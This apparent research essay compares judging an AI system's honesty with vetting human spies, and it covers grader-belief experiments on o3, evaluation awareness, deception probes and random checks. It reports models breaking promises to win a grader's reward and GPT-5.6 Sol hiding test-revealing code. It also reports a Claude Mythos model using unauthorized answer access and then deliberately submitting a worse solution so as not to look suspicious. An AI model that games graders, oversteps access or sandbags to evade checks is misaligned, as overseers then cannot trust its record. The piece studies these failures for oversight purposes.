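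To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that had not included safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. If both copies used the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

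Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law rose during training, though the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training, so the later versions had not simply become more suggestible.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, the latest version broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when they described the reverse. The earliest version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

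The latest version was already breaking its promises at nearly the same rate before it was given the invented documents, so the documents did not teach it this. When they described a grader that valued honesty, it almost stopped breaking promises. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on whether it believed somebody was rewarding honesty. This changes the premise about knowing what the other side can check, because a model acts on its belief about the check, and that belief may be wrong. MI5's officers kept their agents truthful for years because they feared German spies who did not exist, and a model that overestimated its grader might be truthful for a similar reason.

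Some models also look for information about the check. Højmark and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an evaluation by the testing organization METR, hid code that revealed parts of a secret set of tests in its early submissions. They also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorized access to the right answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A controller who limits his agent's accuracy to that of an honest source does so for the same reason. These individual episodes do not show how often models behave this way.

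Reward-seeking lies somewhere between bluffing and disloyalty. A model might pursue approval for its own sake, with no further plan, which makes its behavior hard to predict once nobody is grading it. It might also pursue approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The experiments with o3 cannot distinguish these possibilities, since both kinds of model would do what the grader rewards for as long as its approval mattered to them.

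### Aims of its own

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the more worrying possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered a proposal to confine a new AI system, watch how it behaves and release it only if it behaves well. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with aims its makers would reject will see that good behavior is the best way to be released. It will therefore cooperate while it is weak and act on its real aims once nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. In terms of the timing models, the system acts as its own controller and waits until the stakes are above its threshold.

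Bostrom also imagined a version without pretense, in which a system aims to make its sponsor happy. At first it would do this by being useful. If it later became able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, that would serve the same aim better. Its early record would be sincere but a poor guide to its later behavior. The reward-seeking models are more like this system than like a spy.

One objection is that systems will be clumsy at deception before they become good at it, so developers should get some warning. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos episodes support this, because people noticed what the models had done. But observers can count only the attempts they catch. Developers also train against the misbehavior they find, and Højmark and colleagues point out that this may only teach a model what graders punish in particular settings.

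It is also uncertain whether a hidden aim would survive months of training that constantly alters the model. A human double agent keeps his loyalties while the enemy trains him. Bostrom's argument requires a system that has fairly stable aims and can plan around its own situation. But if such a system always gives the answers its grader wants, training has no failure to correct and so no direct way to remove the aim. Neither point establishes how often training would create such an aim.

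In 2015, the philosopher John Danaher argued that dismissing good behavior as evidence of safety, because a treacherous system would show it too, is a kind of reasoning that might undermine far more of our beliefs than Bostrom intended. The CIA officers who suspected Nosenko made a similar mistake when they treated every helpful report as part of the plot. A more moderate conclusion is that if a treacherous system and a loyal one would behave equally well in every test, the likelihood ratio is 1, and good behavior is evidence of neither loyalty nor treachery. The probability of treachery then has to come from other evidence, such as what is known about how training shapes a model's aims.

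The ratio is exactly 1 only if the treacherous system recognizes every test. There is good evidence that models recognize some of them. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which a model treated their experiment as a trap. In one, it chose the style users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice, which made it look loyal to users. GPT-5.5 reasoned similarly. These examples are hand-picked. In tests designed to bring out such behavior, the o3 versions mentioned graders in their written reasoning about 30% of the time.

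A model can recognize a test without being disloyal, just as most students know when they are taking an exam and do not turn dishonest afterward. But recognition gives a model information about when it is being checked, which a controller has to work hard to get. It also weakens any assessment that relies on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic in March, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR still considered the risk very low but not negligible, and thought that some misbehavior might have gone undetected.

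Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. The report separates two kinds of misalignment, which is behavior or aims that the developer did not intend. It claims that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind that could leave a clean record, it claims that the expected harm is low.

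In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the company's evidence without independently testing the models.

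Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training in good behavior. That is a good reason to trust the models with today's tasks, but it will weaken as they improve. Bostrom's treacherous system would also be harmless while its abilities were limited.

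## Which tests an AI permits that a human source does not

If a case officer asks a spy the same question twice, the spy remembers his first answer and may guess why the officer is asking again. The operator of an AI system can run the same model on the same input repeatedly, with every answer coming from the same starting point. He can also keep everything the system read and measure what happens inside the model as it answers. These differences could make an AI's record better evidence than a spy's.

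The agency's message-reading system is a useful case, because its 97% accuracy on checked items left its nightly all-clear untested.

### The same messages, with and without a check

The agency could take 200 old batches that each contained a warning and that analysts have since read in full. It would give each batch to two fresh copies of the system, telling one in its instructions that analysts will read all the messages that night and the other that nobody will.

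If the system misses 4% of the warnings when it expects a check and 20% when it does not, ordinary error can't explain the gap, because both copies had the same messages. Disloyalty might explain it, but so might training that rewarded effort only when someone checked. In either case, the 97% is a poor guide to whether the all-clear is correct.

Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose the agency is 80% sure that the system is equally truthful whether or not it expects a check, and that such a system would show no gap 95% of the time. A system that is truthful only when checked might show no gap half the time, because it often recognizes both versions as tests. Finding no gap then raises the agency's confidence from 80% to 88%, while finding one lowers it to 29%. If the second kind of system recognized tests well enough to show no gap 90% of the time, finding none would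 raise the agency's confidence only to 81%.

A system can also be equally uninformative in both versions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned hints that the researchers had put in their prompts. The models mentioned the hints 20.7% of the time normally and 21.8% when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that chance could easily produce. When asked directly afterward, they almost always confirmed having seen the hints. Comparing the two versions would have revealed no dependence on observation, even though the models left out the hints about four times in five.

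The comparison also needs the right baseline. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 openly available models harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said instead that the situation was real. On average, the models behaved about equally well under the last two conditions, so the drop from 18.0% to 13.2% does not show that they behaved better because they were being observed. Some individual models changed much more, by up to 44 percentage points. These tests measured willingness to do harm, not truthfulness, but an agency testing for truthfulness could make the same mistake of crediting observation if it compared a warning about a check with no statement at all.

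### When the model doesn't believe the instructions

The main weakness of the comparison is that a model may not believe it when told that nobody will check. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were dealing with real users still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. Without such instructions, their estimates were about as high or higher.

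Models can often tell tests from real use by the material itself. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured what models can recognize when asked, which may be more than they notice or act on while working.

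Some of this ability depends on superficial features. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer indicated whether they were tests, one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. An agency can therefore make its tests harder to recognize by using real messages in their usual format. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, says that replaying conversations from actual use measures misbehavior more accurately. But old messages may still reveal a test, for example by mentioning a ship that has since sunk.

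Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about the grader, which avoided relying on instructions the model might not believe. They did this partly because they thought a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. An intelligence service cannot copy a spy, give the copies opposite beliefs and compare their reports.

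There is some evidence that this method detects what it is meant to. Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of that model trained to cheat on tests. The beliefs about the grader changed the ordinary model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. But the training can have side effects. Both sets of documents made an early version of o3 break its promises much less often, possibly because both mentioned honesty so much. The difference between two copies is therefore more informative than how often either one lies. Some models also recognized these experiments as traps, so changing a model's beliefs reduces the problem of recognition but does not remove it.

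### Choosing what to check after the system has answered

Analysts can more simply keep the system from recognizing a check by waiting until it has answered and then deciding at random whether to check that night's all-clear, because nothing in the messages can show what they will decide.

Intelligence services can also check a human source's reports at random, but often nobody can verify what a spy overheard in a private room. The agency has every message its AI system read, so it can check any all-clear if it commits enough analyst time. Reading one night's 10,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, or roughly a day for ten analysts. Checking one night in 50 would take those analysts about seven days a year.

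The agency should then compare the system's accuracy on the randomly chosen all-clears with its accuracy on equally difficult ones that it knew analysts would check. Similar accuracy would support good faith, and a much higher miss rate in the random sample would count against it. But if the system missed a warning on one night in ten, a year's sample of only seven nights would have about a 52% chance of including even one miss.

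The agency can still learn from a single miss by giving the same batch to fresh copies of the AI. If the copies find the warning when they expect a check and miss it when they do not, the first miss was probably not plain error. If they miss it either way, the cause could be error or a hidden trigger. Analysts could then keep the warning in the batch and remove half of the other messages at a time. If one message acts as a trigger, about 14 rounds of halving would identify it. A case officer has no comparable way to find out which circumstance made a spy lie.

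Random checking has limits for AI systems too. Analysts may need days to discover that an all-clear was false, and the attack may have happened by then. They also can't look up what a foreign minister will decide next month or what the system's own aims are, and random checks on other questions won't expose a lie about either.

### Measuring what happens inside the model

Internal measurements are attractive because engineers can make them on those questions too. They can record the numbers a model computes while it works, called activations, and fit a simple formula, called a probe, to activations from examples whose truth they know. The probe then scores each new statement, for example by how closely its activations resemble those from the false examples. The nearest equivalent for a spy is the polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating.

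The test compares the model's statement with the probe's reading. If a probe that has worked on similar statements indicates that an all-clear is false, that counts against the model's good faith, even before anyone has read the messages. Agreement counts in the model's favor, but only to the extent that the probe is reliable.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before the puzzle models were trained in the way that led them to bluff, then tested it unchanged afterwards. In the ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still told the two kinds of puzzle apart with scores between 0.92 and 0.99, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

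But the probe would have failed as an automatic alarm. Training had shifted the scores, so with the original cutoff the probe misclassified between 55% and 98% of the puzzles on which the models were bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov knew the right answers, so they could see that it still separated the two kinds. An agency would also need some known answers to find the new cutoff, which would come from the items it can check. The models were small, and the puzzles involved only one kind of false answer.

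Probes work less well when lies differ in kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested many probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers, mainly from one nine-billion-parameter model. A standard probe averaged 0.689, the best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results gave 0.797. On one set, in which models had reasons to state things they knew to be false, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

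In one example, the researchers told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson, protect the company's reputation and answer a question about the 737 MAX. The model told the truth, but the standard probe marked the answer as deceptive. A probe fitted to outright lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may have reacted to the model departing from its role. That would be a serious fault in a probe meant to clear honest sources, since an honest source may report something it had reason to withhold.

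In artificial tests of 16 kinds of deception, a probe chosen in advance to match the expected kind beat the standard probe in 12. When Natarajan and colleagues instead fitted probes to labeled examples from the same set they were testing, the scores were at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contain much information about lies for which researchers already have examples, but a service worried about a trusted system's first important lie has no examples of it.

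Internal measurements can also show whether a model has identified a prompt as a likely test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, with a score above 0.7. Nayan and colleagues found that such a signal could remain very clear even after they reworded prompts so that the models' answers no longer showed the distinction. If a model's output doesn't mention a test but its activations suggest that it has recognized one, the agency should give less weight to its good behavior.

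In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these can still be false, so the researchers checked the cases with other methods.

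Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in actual use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they are becoming more important because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026), a British government introduction to monitoring, that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. For now, a clean internal reading should change an officer's belief in a system only modestly.

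### Copies and updates

An AI's record can also be worth less than a spy's, because copies of one model may share the same faults. Three independent readers who each miss 10% of warnings would all miss a given warning only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model may miss nearly the same 10%, so their agreement adds little. An enemy who turns one spy gains control of only that spy's reports, but a trigger planted in a model is in every copy and could mislead every office that uses the model on the same day.

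Using models from different developers should help, although the models may have been trained on much of the same material. The agency can estimate how much it helps by giving the models messages with known answers and counting how often they miss the same warning. It cannot be sure the models would also differ on kinds of warning it has never thought to test.

One advantage of the copies' similarity is that analysts who discover a flaw in one copy know to look for it in the others, whereas catching one dangle doesn't help them find what is wrong with the next volunteer.

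An update can make a model's earlier record weak evidence about its current behavior. The late version of o3 depended far more on the grader's supposed wishes than the early one did, and some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models lost much of their honesty and regained it within 160 training steps. New instructions or tools can also change how a system behaves, even if the model itself stays the same.

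An intelligence service rarely learns when an enemy has turned a human source, but it can record when it updates an AI system and keep the old version. It can then give both versions the same messages for several weeks and have analysts examine where they disagree. If the new version misses warnings that the old one found, the old version's record should no longer count for much in judging the new one. Agreement is reassuring about ordinary messages but not about rare ones, which may never come up during the comparison. If an outside company runs the system, the service depends on that company to tell it about changes.

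### One false report among 10,000

Suppose a system produces 10,000 reports, one of which is false because it contains a rare trigger. The agency checks 300 at random, so it has a 3% chance of checking the false one. If all 300 prove true, an agency that was 80% sure there was no such trigger should now be 80.5% sure. The 3/*n* bound is still correct in putting the system's overall rate of falsehood at no more than about 1%, but that rate would allow 100 false reports.

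Repeating the exercise improves the odds slowly. If each of ten successive sets of 10,000 reports contained one false report, and the agency checked 300 from each set, it would have a 26% chance of finding at least one of the false reports. If the false report must be among the 200 most important, the agency can do better by checking all of those. It could also test possible triggers by running the same warning with thousands of different greetings, dates or names, but an adversary can choose a phrase the testers won't think of.

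A probe can help analysts choose which 300 reports to check. The table gives the chance that the false report is among the 300 with the most suspicious scores. It assumes that the scores of true and false reports follow bell curves of equal width, and that a probe performs on these reports as it did in the experiments.

| How the agency chooses 300 reports | Probe's score | Chance of including the false one |
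|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 3% |
| Standard probe, on the lies it handled worst | 0.374 | 1% |
| Best single probe, on average | 0.721 | 15% |
| Best probe for each kind of lie, chosen afterward | 0.797 | 24% |
| A probe like the one for the bluffing models | 0.95 | 67% |

Even a mediocre probe is about five times as good as a random draw, but a probe for the wrong kind of lie can be worse than random. The agency therefore should not use all its checks on the reports a probe flags. It also should not assume that a model with a planted trigger will register its false answer as false, since some of the tampered models that Asad and colleagues studied did not.

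### Whether an AI can judge a source from a verified record

Since human checking is expensive, an agency might ask a second AI to examine the first one's record. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in a very simple case.

In Nik Khah's game, a player chooses between two options, one worth a point and the other worth nothing, and a source reports the result. The source is accurate for four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. An honest source gives the same reports after a swap as a lying source gives without one, so the player cannot tell from the reports alone whether the source is lying.

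The model also sees a verified record, which shows the real result of one later round beside what the source reported. If the two match, the source is honest, because under the rules a source who starts lying will lie in every later round. The model has to answer with a single letter and cannot write out any reasoning. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings.

Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying source, but it also labeled honest sources as liars 38% of the time when the options had not swapped and 58% of the time when they had. Llama 3.1 70B identified more than 99% of the liars and mislabeled honest sources 26% and 48% of the time in the same two conditions. Nik Khah treats the 38% as the main finding. The other three rates for honest sources are less secure under rules fixed before the experiment, because the models sometimes answered incorrectly even when the prompt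 stated the answer.

That was not a problem for the 38%, since the larger Qwen model was right every time when the prompt stated that nothing had changed. Irrelevant details affected its verdict on honest sources. Its accuracy fell by 35 percentage points when the record covered the sixth round instead of the fifth. It cleared 81% of honest sources when the history read like sports commentary and only 38% when it read like the minutes of a meeting. The Llama model was more sensitive to which letter stood for "honest". Both models date from 2024, and a model given more room to reason might do better.

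An accusation from such a judge would be weak evidence. Suppose that 80 of 100 sources are honest and that the judge catches all 20 liars but also accuses 38% of the honest sources. It would accuse about 50 sources, 30 of them honest. A service that dismissed everyone the judge accused would repeat the CIA's mistake with its genuine volunteers. Being cleared would be much stronger evidence, because the larger Qwen model never cleared a liar in this game.

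That last result can't safely be applied outside the game. Nik Khah's liar lies every time, so one confirmed report proves honesty. The chickenfeed argument is about a source who tells the truth whenever a check is likely, and one confirmed report from him proves almost nothing. A judge could reasonably hesitate to clear a source for this reason, but the models' hesitation varied with wording and letters, and the game's rules excluded a selective liar.

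The models also had trouble acting on their own verdicts. In a separate prompt about the same history, Nik Khah asked which of two new options would pay. When the Qwen models had correctly said that the source reported the opposite of every result, they still chose the source's reported winner more than 80% of the time. An agency would therefore have to test both whether an AI judge recognizes a bad source and whether it then stops relying on that source. To test how well the judge assesses double agents, the game would need sources that lie only in some rounds, and the judge would need to know whether the source could foresee which round someone would check.
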